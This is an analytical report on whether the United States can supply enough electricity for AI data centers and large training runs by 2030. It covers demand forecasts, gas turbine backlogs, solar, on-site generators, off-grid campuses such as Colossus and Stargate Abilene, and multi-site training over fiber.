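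In October, FERC rejected the curtailment plan, which could have let developers connect sooner, without new power plants, by accepting cuts to their supply. FERC did approve a registry of large loads, which will give PJM better information about where those loads are and how quickly they will grow.

Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that some of the other grid operators made load flexibility a focus of their November proposals, which responded to FERC's June orders. Holland & Knight say the new rules will affect how often a project may face curtailment. Until FERC settles the rules, developers in those regions can't be sure how many hours a year they would have to cut demand in return for an earlier connection.

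## Building enough new power plants

Flexible demand makes better use of existing power plants, but Epoch AI expects it to cover only part of what AI will need by 2030. The rest has to come from new plants or from old ones that stay open. How much they must supply depends on the demand forecast, and the main forecasts for the United States differ by a factor of three.

### Why the demand forecasts differ

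In August 2025, EPRI estimated that US AI data centers had about 5 GW of capacity and could have more than 50 GW by 2030. In December, Epoch AI gave a range of 30 to 80 GW, then tested its argument against 100 GW, about four times California's average demand. Epoch AI also mentions estimates near 250 GW, but doubts that the industry will build that much capacity, which would cost about $7.5 trillion.

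EPRI's figure summarizes four projections:

| Basis of the projection | Growth per year | US AI capacity in 2030 (GW) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Installed Nvidia computing capacity keeps growing, less efficiency gains | 64% | 60 |
| Chip makers expand production quickly | 70% | 70 |
| Large cloud companies keep raising spending at the 2025 rate | 40% | 50 |
| Spending follows Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast | 5% | 30 |

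The last two growth rates apply to yearly spending rather than capacity, so even 5 percent growth leads to 30 GW. EPRI estimates that the $371 billion planned for 2025 buys about 10 GW, since roughly half the money goes to chips, enough for five million Nvidia B200s that need about 2 kilowatts each. Flat spending would still add 10 GW a year worldwide.

The 40 percent projection is hard to reproduce. EPRI projects a total of 100 GW, half of it in the United States. If total capacity grew by 40 percent a year, the 10 GW that EPRI assumed for the whole world would become 54 GW in five years. If yearly additions started at 14 GW in 2025 and grew by 40 percent a year through 2029, as EPRI describes, the total would be about 163 GW.

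The one-half US share is also an uncertain assumption. Pilz and colleagues found that 75 percent of the computing performance in their data on large clusters was in the United States, and at that share EPRI's 60 GW would become 90 GW. The projection also depends on the starting capacity. If half of the 30 GW that Epoch AI later estimated for all chips sold by the end of 2025 is in the United States, the country began 2026 with 15 GW. Four years of growth at 40 percent would bring it to 58 GW, and at 64 percent to 108 GW. Epoch AI's 100 GW, which was meant as an aggressive assumption, no longer looks extreme.

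Some other forecasts look larger because they include every data center. One that EPRI reviewed rises from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, an increase of 50 GW.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts energy use rather than power capacity. According to its 2026 figures, summarized in Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, AI-focused data centers used 155 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2025. In the IEA's base case, all data centers use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, and AI accounts for about half. AI's half equals an average power draw of about 54 GW. If AI data centers run at 70 percent of capacity on average, a figure EPRI uses, they would need 77 GW of capacity worldwide. If half of that were in the US, the US would need 38 GW, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

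The IEA's high and low scenarios for 2030 are within about 100 terawatt-hours of the base case. Ritchie explains that data centers take years to build and that chips, equipment and local power are all in short supply, so the scenarios can't diverge much before 2030. The forecast therefore already includes a supply limit, which makes it a poor guide to how much power AI companies would use if they could get it.

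### Gas turbines and their order books

Gas is the main candidate for new supply because gas plants can run day and night and be built fairly quickly. Epoch AI estimates that smaller simple-cycle turbines, which let their hot exhaust escape, take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, while larger combined-cycle plants, which are more efficient, take 36 to 48 months. Some developers choose small turbines derived from jet engines because they can be installed quickly, although in a handful of examples from the Energy Information Administration these cost over 50 percent more than combined-cycle plants.

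Those times depend on getting a turbine. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries have about 85 percent of the turbine market, and all three have orders that will take years to fill.

| Maker | Backlog (GW) | Recent output (GW a year) | Planned output (GW a year) | Delivery of new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122, including reservations | 20 (target rate for the third quarter of 2026) | 24 in 2028, 30 in 2030 | 2031 |
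| Siemens Energy | 69 | 15 to 16 | Over 30 by 2028 | About three years |
| Mitsubishi Heavy | 32 to 35 | – | Twice the 2024 level | Up to five years |

GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog grew from 100 GW to 116 GW in the second quarter of 2026 and reached 122 GW by the end of October, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*. The company expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reports that 63 GW of the 116 GW consisted of production slots that customers had reserved but not yet turned into firm orders. Some of those customers may never place firm orders.

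In January GE Vernova had sold out of gas turbines through 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026). By July it was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026), and customers had already booked more than half of its 2031 output (Jaffe, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, 2026). A developer that orders a large GE Vernova turbine today will probably not have it running by 2030, so the supply for this decade has to come mostly from turbines already ordered.

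Shipments are also lower than the plans suggest. GE Vernova shipped 3 GW in the second quarter, a rate of 12 GW a year. Jaffe reports that Siemens Energy expects to deliver 15 to 16 GW this year, whereas Epoch AI had assumed production capacity of 22 GW a year from 2025 to 2027. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) reports that Mitsubishi Power's head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa puts world demand above 100 GW a year, three times the pre-pandemic level. At their present rates, GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together can make about 36 GW.

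### Why turbine makers expand slowly

The gas in the hottest part of a gas turbine is above the melting point of the metal blades, so the blades need special alloys, internal cooling channels and protective coatings. Few foundries can cast them, and a turbine maker that wants to double its output needs these foundries to expand too.

So far, turbine makers have mostly increased output at their existing factories. GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its turbine plants by the middle of 2026 and expected to reach 400 by December. It thinks much of the growth to 30 GW will fit inside the same buildings. Siemens Energy has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025 and plans to add capacity for another 15.

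The makers could probably afford to add more capacity. GE Vernova returned $5.7 billion to shareholders in the first nine months of 2026 and doubled its share buyback program to $20 billion. But the makers are wary because they had far more factory capacity than orders in the past decade. A new factory takes many years to pay for itself, and the AI boom may not last that long. Mitsubishi's finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, said in August that doubling capacity does not mean "immediately seeking to book twice as many orders". GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said he needed more time before discussing contracts for 2032, and an analyst at BNP Paribas told reporters that the company's move to 30 GW would depend on firm orders.

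Investors share the worry. El Balad's *سيمنس إنرجي تستهدف زيادة أرباحها إلى 22% بحلول 2030* reports that by November, Siemens Energy's shares had fallen about 36 percent from their April record as doubts grew about the data center boom. Chief executive Christian Bruch responded that data centers were only part of the business, according to cash.ch's *Siemens Energy will Tempo nach Rekordjahr hoch halten*.

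Turbine makers also profit from scarcity. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. With full order books and rising prices, makers have limited reason to expand quickly. Customers can change this by paying more of the cost in advance, and Siemens Energy already collects deposits and reservation fees. The makers may also be growing more confident. Siemens Energy now thinks high demand could last until 2035, according to Penrod's (2026) *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*. But a factory approved in 2027 would add little to the power supply in 2030.

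High power plant prices matter less to AI companies than to other buyers. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that gas plants cost about $1 billion per gigawatt. Even if that cost has since tripled, a one-gigawatt plant would cost less than a tenth as much as a one-gigawatt data center, which costs roughly $32 billion.

### How much of the gas reaches AI

Nobody publishes the number of gigawatts on order for AI. US data center operators accounted for around 60 percent of the 14 GW of turbines that Siemens Energy sold in the first three quarters of its 2025 fiscal year, according to Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy’s gas turbine boom brives highest-ever order backlog of €136bn*. In November 2026, data centers made up a little over a quarter of the gas division's sales. This share can be lower because sales also include maintenance and turbines from older orders. At GE Vernova, 20 percent of about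 100 gas customers are data center operators, but their share of the capacity could be much higher or lower. None of these figures count the turbines that utilities buy to serve data centers as data center demand.

The US share is easier to estimate. Epoch AI put it at around 40 percent of revenue for GE Vernova and 20 percent for the other two in 2024. It has since risen at Siemens Energy, where the United States accounted for 41 percent of orders in fiscal 2026 (€27.7 billion of €68.1 billion), according to *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı*. Those orders include grid equipment, but the US share of turbines looks similar, at 40 percent in the first quarter of that year, according to Inspenet's *Record orders for gas turbines boost Siemens*.

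Grid planners count about 80 percent of a gas plant's rated output as accredited capacity, because plants break down and fuel deliveries can fail in very cold weather. Supplying a 1 GW data center therefore requires about 1.25 GW of new gas plants.

Suppose GE Vernova ships 20 GW and Siemens Energy 16 GW in each year from 2026 to 2029:

(20 + 16) × 4 = 144 GW of turbines

144 × 0.40 ≈ 58 GW in the United States

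58 × 0.80 ≈ 46 GW of accredited capacity

According to Ritchie, the IEA expects data centers to account for as much as half of the growth in US electricity demand. Half of the new gas capacity would give AI 23 GW, or about 31 GW if both companies meet their expansion plans. Turbines from Mitsubishi and the smaller makers would add to either figure, but turbines that arrive late in 2029 for combined-cycle plants might not be running by 2030.

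### Solar power and batteries

US developers installed about 40 GW of solar power in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that federal policy holds installations at that rate, which would add 200 GW in five years. It divides that total by five to get 40 GW for data centers.

A solar farm needs about five times the capacity of a data center that it powers around the clock. A sunny part of the United States gets the equivalent of five hours of full midday sun a day. A 1 GW data center uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day, so it needs 24 ÷ 5 = 4.8 GW of panels, before losses. At Epoch AI's figure of 30 square kilometers per gigawatt, these would cover about 144 square kilometers, more than twice the area of Manhattan. If the panels powered the data center directly for ten hours a day, batteries would have to supply the other 14 gigawatt-hours.

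Solar connected to the grid needs fewer batteries, because other plants run at night, but grid planners give it less credit. PJM accredits solar at 13 percent, partly because its grid is under the most strain on winter mornings and evenings. At that rate, 200 GW of panels count as 26 GW rather than 40 GW. Batteries raise the value of solar by moving its output to the evening. The United States added roughly 20 GW of batteries between 2024 and 2025, and at that pace it would have about 100 GW by 2030. But a battery that runs for a few hours can't power a data center through a cloudy week.

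US factories could already make 55 GW of solar panels a year by mid-2025, so panels are not scarce. The delays come from permits, installation and above all grid connection, which can take five to seven years for a conventional solar project. Epoch AI thinks a data center that buys its own solar plant and agrees to flexible demand could cut this wait to two years.

### Nuclear, geothermal and coal

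New reactors will contribute almost nothing by 2030. The most recent large ones in the United States, two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took well over a decade to build and cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW, or about $16 billion per gigawatt. That is half the cost of a gigawatt data center. Restarting a closed reactor is much quicker and cheaper, but few are in good enough condition. Owners have been working to restart three: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and a unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Together they have a rated output of about 2.2 GW, nearly all of which would count as accredited capacity.

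Geothermal plants use heat from deep underground and also run day and night. Newer designs use drilling methods from the oil and gas industry to reach hot rock in places without natural hot springs. According to Epoch AI, one pilot project is running and several startups promise hundreds of megawatts by 2028. Epoch AI considers 40 GW plausible by 2035, which would be too late for the training runs in EPRI's forecast.

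Keeping an old coal plant open takes no construction, though it may need expensive repairs. At PJM's ratings, a gigawatt of coal that stays open provides as much accredited capacity as 6.5 GW of new solar. In May 2025, just before the roughly 1.4 GW J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to close, the Energy Department used emergency powers to order it to keep running, and then renewed the order. Such orders preserve existing supply without adding to it.

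### Does the sum reach 100 GW?

Epoch AI argues that the United States can add enough power for AI. Older forecasts had the country adding more than 100 GW of gas by 2030, or 80 GW of accredited capacity, the amount grid operators count on when supply is tight. Epoch AI adds 40 GW from solar and tens of gigawatts, possibly more than 100, from flexible demand. AI companies would not get all of this power, but Epoch AI expects them to outbid other buyers.

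Some evidence supports the bidding argument. Bruch said in August that data centers had taken up so much turbine capacity that many other customers had put off their decisions. These customers still need power, though, and some will return. Strazik has described active talks in Brazil, Qatar, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Mexico, and according to Euronext, the war in Iran has led Middle Eastern governments to order more power equipment. AI companies can outbid a factory owner more easily than they can outbid a government worried about blackouts.

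A more cautious account uses the gas calculation above, PJM's rating for solar with half going to AI, and a quarter of the Duke estimate for flexible demand:

| Source | Before sharing with other users (GW) | Cautious account for AI (GW) |
|---|---:|---:|
| New gas | 80 | 23 |
| New solar | 40 | 13 |
| Flexible demand | 76 | 19 |
| Reactor restarts | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 198 | 57 |

Adding the 15 GW that US AI data centers may already have had at the end of 2025 brings the cautious total to 72 GW. This would cover EPRI's main projections and most of Epoch AI's range, but it is 28 GW short of 100 GW. The estimate is rough, and a different guess about AI's share would change it by 20 GW or more.

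Pipelines, permits and labor could limit how much new generating capacity gets built. Gas plants need pipelines, and Gas Processing News' *GE Vernova expects 80 GW of gas turbine contracts by year's end* (2025) lists these, along with state and local permits, among the biggest obstacles. Pipelines that cross state lines are especially hard to build. A training site near the gas fields of Texas or Pennsylvania can avoid much of this problem, but a plant near Boston can't. Power plants also compete with data centers for electricians, welders and pipefitters, and training more of them takes time even when there is money to do it.

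Federal policy has turned against wind and solar. A law passed in July 2025 ends tax credits for projects that started construction after July 4, 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. Projects that started earlier generally have about four years to finish, so solar additions could hold up for a while and then drop. Wind is already weaker, and Martucci reports that GE Vernova's wind orders fell sharply in the second quarter because of soft US demand.

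Retirements could matter more than any of these. In July 2025 the Energy Department warned that 104 GW of dependable capacity was due to retire by 2030 and that blackouts could become about a hundred times as common if nothing replaced it. The warning supported the administration's case for keeping coal plants open, and it counted little of the capacity from projects at an early stage of planning. But even closing 10 GW of coal would remove 8.4 GW of accredited capacity, nearly a fifth of what the gas calculation adds for the whole country. PJM's failure to buy enough capacity in its July 2026 auction is less dramatic than the department's warning but harder to dismiss, although much of the shortfall later disappeared from utilities' forecasts.

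EPRI was less confident than Epoch AI and thought the difficulty of building power plants and transmission lines could hold back the growth of data centers (Huq, 2025).

A national power shortage would hurt smaller AI companies and ordinary electricity customers sooner than the largest AI developers, who can pay more for a turbine or a power contract. The largest training run in EPRI's forecast for 2030 would take 6 to 22 percent of the cautious total, and its developer could divert power to it from other work.

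## Generating power at the data center

Generators built beside a data center can shorten a training site's wait for its own grid connection. Large AI developers can outbid most buyers for new power plants elsewhere on the grid, but those plants don't shorten the wait. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generators for AI, about 20 GW of it placed in the second quarter of 2026. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the underlying data, so outsiders can't easily check the figure. If most of this equipment arrives by 2030, the earlier estimate of 23 GW of new gas power for AI is far too low, partly because it left out engines and fuel cells.

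### Starting early, connecting less or staying off-grid

Developers most often use on-site generators to open a data center before its grid connection arrives, then keep them as backup. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that AI cloud companies earn $10 million to $12 million in revenue per megawatt each year, so opening a 200 MW site six months early brings in at least $1 billion.

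On-site power can also reduce the size of the grid connection. A 1,000 MW data center with 1,200 MW of its own generators might have a grid connection of only 250 MW. The utility then has much less to build, but if all the generators failed, the site would have to shed 750 MW of load at once.

A site can also operate entirely off the grid. This requires far more money upfront because the developer has to pay for a whole power plant. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost at about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

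Grid power is usually cheaper than power generated on site. Curcio (2026), in *Beyond the Grid*, compared nine on-site technologies and found none cheaper than the grid. A combined-cycle gas plant produces electricity at $47 per megawatt-hour, but supplying a complete site this way costs about $114. The extra cost matters less than opening sooner. At $50 per megawatt-hour above the grid price, a 1 GW site would pay about $440 million more a year, which is less than the $480 million of chip time it would gain by opening one month earlier.

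### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator. Industrial turbines work the same way but are designed for use on the ground, with simpler parts and lower temperatures. Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, like a car engine. Fuel cells convert gas to electricity through a chemical reaction without burning it. Pandey and colleagues gave these figures in December 2025:

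| Equipment | Size of one unit | Cost per kW | Delivery time | Installation | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | 5–10 minutes |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | – | About 20 minutes |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for the larger ones | 10 minutes |
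| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | – | Weeks | – |

The main turbine makers are booked past 2030, but engine makers have more room to expand because utilities buy fewer engines and most engine parts don't need the rare alloys used in turbine blades. INNIO, which makes the widely used Jenbacher engines, expects to raise its annual production capacity from 3.5 GW in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030. Buyers tend to take whatever equipment a supplier can deliver on time, even if it uses more fuel.

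Fuel cells use 6,000 to 7,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour, about as little as a large combined-cycle plant. A simple-cycle turbine uses 1.5 to 1.8 times as much. At $7.70 per million Btu, a price for eastern Colorado, fuel costs about $50 per megawatt-hour for a fuel cell and $70 to $97 for a simple-cycle turbine. Spreading the purchase cost over 20 years at 7 percent interest, with the equipment running 8,000 hours a year, adds about $41 per megawatt-hour for the fuel cell and $22 for the turbine. The totals are about $90 for the fuel cell and $90 to $120 for the turbine, before maintenance and spare units. Maintenance probably removes much of the fuel cell's advantage, because its stacks last only five or six years.

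Engines cost about as much to buy as aeroderivative turbines and use less fuel than turbines when running at 50 to 80 percent of full output. But they need frequent maintenance. A fleet of 500 engines that each need a minor service every 2,000 hours would require about 40 services a week.

Power from small gas plants costs more than power from large ones. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, modeled turbine plants of different sizes with diesel backup. Power from a 10 to 20 MW plant cost $250 to $300 per megawatt-hour, and the cost fell by about $150 per megawatt-hour as plant size approached 320 MW.

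### How many spare generators a site needs

The US grid supplies power about 99.93 percent of the time, or all but roughly six hours a year. It is this reliable because thousands of generators back each other up, whereas an off-grid site has to buy its own spare generators.

A site that draws 1 GW needs 20 units of 50 MW. Suppose that each unit is out of service 5 percent of the time, for repairs or maintenance, and that the units fail independently. If the site installs n units, it has full power whenever no more than n − 20 are out:

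share of time at full power = sum, for k from 0 to n − 20, of C(n, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(n − k)

Here k is the number of units out of service, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose those k units from n. At $1,850 per kilowatt, the first 20 units cost $1.85 billion.

| Units installed | Share of time at full power | Cost of the spares |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 35.8% | – |
| 22 | 90.5% | $185 million |
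| 24 | 99.4% | $370 million |
| 26 | 99.98% | $555 million |

Vendors recommend at least one spare generator to cover a sudden failure, and sometimes a second to allow for maintenance. Matching the grid's reliability takes six spares, or 30 percent more equipment, which adds about $6 per megawatt-hour to the cost of electricity.

A training site may not need more than two spare generating units. When three of its 22 units are out, it is short by only 50 MW, and the operator can slow the chips slightly. On average, the site would lack 0.6 percent of the energy it needs, compared with 5 percent with no spares. If training slowed in proportion to power, the two spares would save about $250 million of chip time a year, which is more than they cost to buy.

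Larger units need more spare capacity. A site with two 500 MW units would need a third to maintain full power if one failed, which is 50 percent more equipment. Hot weather also reduces turbine output, so a desert site needs extra units. None of these spares help if the gas pipeline loses pressure, because every unit then stops.

### Colossus, Abilene and Meta's plants in Ohio

xAI made on-site power popular among AI developers. In 2024 it built the first 100,000-GPU stage of Colossus 1 in Memphis in four months, using rented 16 MW turbines and 34 truck-mounted gas generators. The site now takes power from the grid except at peak times, when it falls back on its own generation, according to Epoch AI.

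Holbrook and colleagues report that the cluster's demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second during training, which wore out the turbine shafts. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) models a site with several turbines and finds that such swings could damage them unless the operator smooths the demand or adds other equipment.

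For Colossus 2, xAI put the data center in Memphis and the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, which placed the plant's air permit under a different regulator. The NAACP (2026), a civil rights group, alleges in its complaint that xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 gas turbines there without a permit between August and December 2025. Mississippi's regulator had allowed this because it considered the turbines temporary. According to DeSoto County News, the plaintiffs' lawyers say federal law has no exemption for temporary turbines.

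In March 2026 Mississippi approved a permanent xAI plant of 41 turbines totaling 1.2 GW. About 20 turbines were already running (E&E News, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*). Opponents appealed the permit on April 9 (Southern Environmental Law Center, *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi*, 2026). Five days later the NAACP sued in federal court, seeking penalties of up to $124,400 for each day of violation (Bloomberg Government, *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*).

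Earthjustice, which represents the plaintiffs suing xAI, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In October the judge rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to block the suit, and then xAI's motion to dismiss it. By late November the court had not decided whether xAI broke the law. So far the dispute has barely delayed xAI, because the turbines ran while the permit was pending.

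At Stargate Abilene, the developer Crusoe installed five aeroderivative and five industrial turbines with a combined rating of 360 MW, about a third of the facility power the site now needs. Crusoe always planned to connect Abilene to the grid and keep the turbines as backup. Because the turbines replace diesel generators, the site saves some of their cost.

Meta has been working with the pipeline company Williams on two 200 MW gas plants in New Albany, Ohio. One, Socrates South, has 15 turbines of three different models and 15 small engines, with a total rating of 306 MW. In normal operation, some of the turbines supply the 200 MW, and if one trips, the engines start quickly to replace the lost power. A mixed fleet is harder to maintain, so Williams probably bought whatever it could get soonest. Meta's much larger Hyperion site in Louisiana takes its power from the grid, for which the utility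 Entergy is building gas plants.

### Off-grid sites above one gigawatt

In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. Less than a year later, developers were building or planning several.

The most advanced is OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which will have 1.4 GW of IT power. More than 500 Jenbacher engines, rated at 2.3 GW in total, will supply it. Most of the extra capacity is for cooling on the hottest days, and spares account for another 10 to 17 percent. Holbrook and colleagues wrote on September 10, 2026, that the campus was about to start operating.

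OpenAI and Oracle also plan to power Project Jupiter, a 1.3 GW site in New Mexico, with 2.45 GW of fuel cells. Anthropic will have over 1.5 GW of off-grid generation at a campus in Texas, and Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid aeroderivative turbines in Armstrong County, Texas.

There is no good evidence that any site already runs more than 1 GW off-grid. The five largest operating sites in Epoch AI's November data each had at least 636 MW of IT power. Shackelford was not among them, so only part of it can have been running. Colossus 2 has a permit for 1.2 GW of turbines, but Epoch AI's estimate of its IT power implies about 1.7 GW of facility power. Unless that estimate is much too high, the site must get some of its electricity from elsewhere. SemiAnalysis projects that US data centers with on-site primary power will have a total of about 3 GW of IT power by the end of 2026.

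### Solar power with batteries and gas

In December 2024, five researchers from Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids proposed powering training sites with off-grid solar panels, batteries and gas generators. Paces searched the US Southwest for suitable land near gas pipelines and found room for 1,200 GW, 95 percent of it on private land, according to pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024).

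Scale Microgrids estimated the cost using the study's calculator, published by offgridai-us (2024). It simulates the panels' output from local weather data, calculates the power flows between panels, batteries, generators and data center, and converts the result into yearly costs. After modeling thousands of combinations, the researchers found that a system with 44 percent solar power would cost about the same as gas alone. In North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, they put the extra cost of 90 percent solar at $23 per megawatt-hour. For a 1 GW site, that is about $200 million a year, less than 1 percent of the cost of building it. They think a well-planned project could go from concept to operation in 12 to 18 months. Paces and Scale Microgrids both work in this business and would benefit if developers adopted the idea.

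The land requirement is large but not prohibitive in a desert. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) describes a 500 MW example from the study that needs 19.7 square miles of solar panels. At that density, using all 1,200 GW would take an area roughly the size of Pennsylvania.

Winter is a harder problem, because a system that gets 90 percent of its energy from the sun over a year can still need its generators for nearly the whole load during a week of cloud. The example in the calculator's documentation pairs a 100 MW data center with 250 MW of solar and 125 MW of generators. A site like this needs at least as much gas equipment as one that runs on gas alone, so the panels reduce its fuel use and emissions but not its dependence on generator makers.

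Relying less on generators requires many more solar panels. Vernon's *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* estimates that a 100 MW data center that gets only 1 percent of its yearly electricity from generators would need 526 MW of solar capacity in Yuma, Arizona, or 851 MW in San Antonio. The Yuma system would cost about $7,000 per kilowatt of data center power, more than three times as much as gas turbines.

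Newkirk and colleagues left out the generators. They required the system to supply the full load in 99 percent of hours, and found that its cost depended mostly on the worst five days of sunlight rather than the yearly average. Power cost $210 per megawatt-hour at a site in Colorado and $610 at one in foggy northern California, although the two sites get nearly the same amount of sunshine per year. In West Texas it cost $270 with equipment that avoids converting the panels' direct current to alternating current, and $330 without it.

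The analysis still ranks solar first in 85 percent of US locations because it counts the value of starting earlier. It prices delay at $2.40 per GPU-hour, the rental price of an H100. For 100,000 GPUs, a year's delay would cost $2.1 billion, about 18 times the site's annual electricity bill at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 85 percent figure assumes that solar takes two years to build and gas takes four. If gas takes three years, the figure falls to 55 percent.

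The ranking depends on these construction times, which favor solar. The model's gas plants use only turbines, but a developer can get engines in 15 to 24 months, and fuel cells are quick to install. Its grid waits are based on the queue for power plants, which is a poor guide to how long data centers wait. Large gas plants produce cheaper power than off-grid solar in most of the country, so a developer that can get engines within two years has little reason to choose solar for speed.

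Nobody has built an off-grid solar system close to a gigawatt. As of August 2025, Reinhardt, whose company develops software for such systems, knew of no data center running on one. The closest example is a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, which Crusoe and Redwood Materials have run since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and used electric-car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that the data center was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months.

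### Pipelines, air permits and the return to the grid

A gigawatt of engines needs about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. In Texas, developers can often build their own pipeline with approval from one state agency, as Crusoe sought to do at Abilene. Pipelines that need federal approval take longer. The one for Project Jupiter was due on August 15, 2026, but regulators had not approved its route by then. The pipeline company now aims for February 2027, and SemiAnalysis expects the first gas in April or May. A gas contract is better evidence that a project is real than a permit application. One Texas campus has applied to run 5,230 MW of generators but has contracted for enough gas to run about 750 MW.

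Air permits are stricter for large plants. Under federal rules, a simple-cycle gas plant that could emit 250 tons a year of any one pollutant needs a full review, which can take a year or more. With good pollution controls, a plant reaches that limit for nitrogen oxides at about 259 MW. In Dallas and Houston, where the air is already polluted, the limit is 25 tons a year, or about 26 MW at the same emission rate. A gigawatt site that burns gas for its power can therefore rarely avoid the review.

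Project Jupiter's developers tried to stay under the 250-ton emissions threshold by splitting their turbines into two plants, each with a limit just below it. New Mexico's regulator objected that it could not enforce limits so close to the threshold. The developers lowered the limits slightly, but after about 7,000 public comments they withdrew the plan and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. The state's supreme court still paused the permit proceeding in August 2026.

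Equipment shortages also make it more expensive to get power quickly. Some buyers now purchase other companies' places in the turbine queue. In one sale, the buyer paid 16 percent more than the turbine's original price, or 46 percent more with all costs included. Shortages of transformers and switchgear can delay an on-site plant just as they can delay a grid connection.

Developers who overcome these obstacles usually still want a grid connection, since grid power is cheaper and more reliable. Liberty Energy, for example, plans to start powering a campus in West Texas with its own generators in late 2027 and may add a grid connection in 2028.

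## Training one model across several sites

A developer that can't get several gigawatts at one site, from the grid or its own generators, can use multi-site training, in which several smaller data centers linked by dedicated fiber train one model together. The run needs as much electricity as it would at one site, but no single utility has to supply all of it.

### How sites share a batch

The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Every site keeps a full copy of the model and, in each training step, processes a share of a batch of text proportional to its computing capacity. From that share it calculates a gradient, which has one number per parameter and indicates how to adjust the model to improve its predictions. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients and make the same adjustment to every copy. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one site had processed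 the whole batch.

Chips also split individual layers and matrix multiplications among themselves, which takes much more communication. That communication stays inside each site, and only gradients travel between sites.

A multi-site run can also adapt to local power shortages. If a 500 MW site in a 10 GW run has to halve its power on a hot afternoon, the operator can give it a smaller share of each batch. The whole run loses 2.5 percent of its power, and each step takes about 2.5 percent longer.

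### The 10 GW design

In October 2025 Epoch AI studied the feasibility of training across several sites, using a hypothetical run larger than any company has attempted. The design places 23 data centers beside gas plants in the eastern United States that each have 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, for a total of 10 GW. The plant with the most spare capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only 2 percent of the electricity it could in a year. A 4,800 km ring of fiber connects the sites.

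The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for any one token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Training requires about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which takes 100 days at 30 percent utilization. For comparison, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters and trained on over 30 trillion tokens.

The time available for each step depends on the batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, the extra accuracy is worth little. Epoch AI puts this at 1.1 billion tokens for the hypothetical run, which gives

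2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million steps

8.64 million seconds ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step

Epoch AI allows synchronization to add at most 5 percent to the time for each step, or about 250 milliseconds. Light in fiber takes 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a trip around the ring takes 24 milliseconds. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10^15 bits). The sites divide the gradient into pieces and pass partial sums around the ring in both directions, so each link carries about one full gradient each way. This takes 192 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second, and the travel time brings the total to 216 milliseconds.

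Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI finds that the network would cost little compared with the data centers. Laying the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million. The $410 million total is less than 1 percent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers, and the computing racks would cost another $150 billion.

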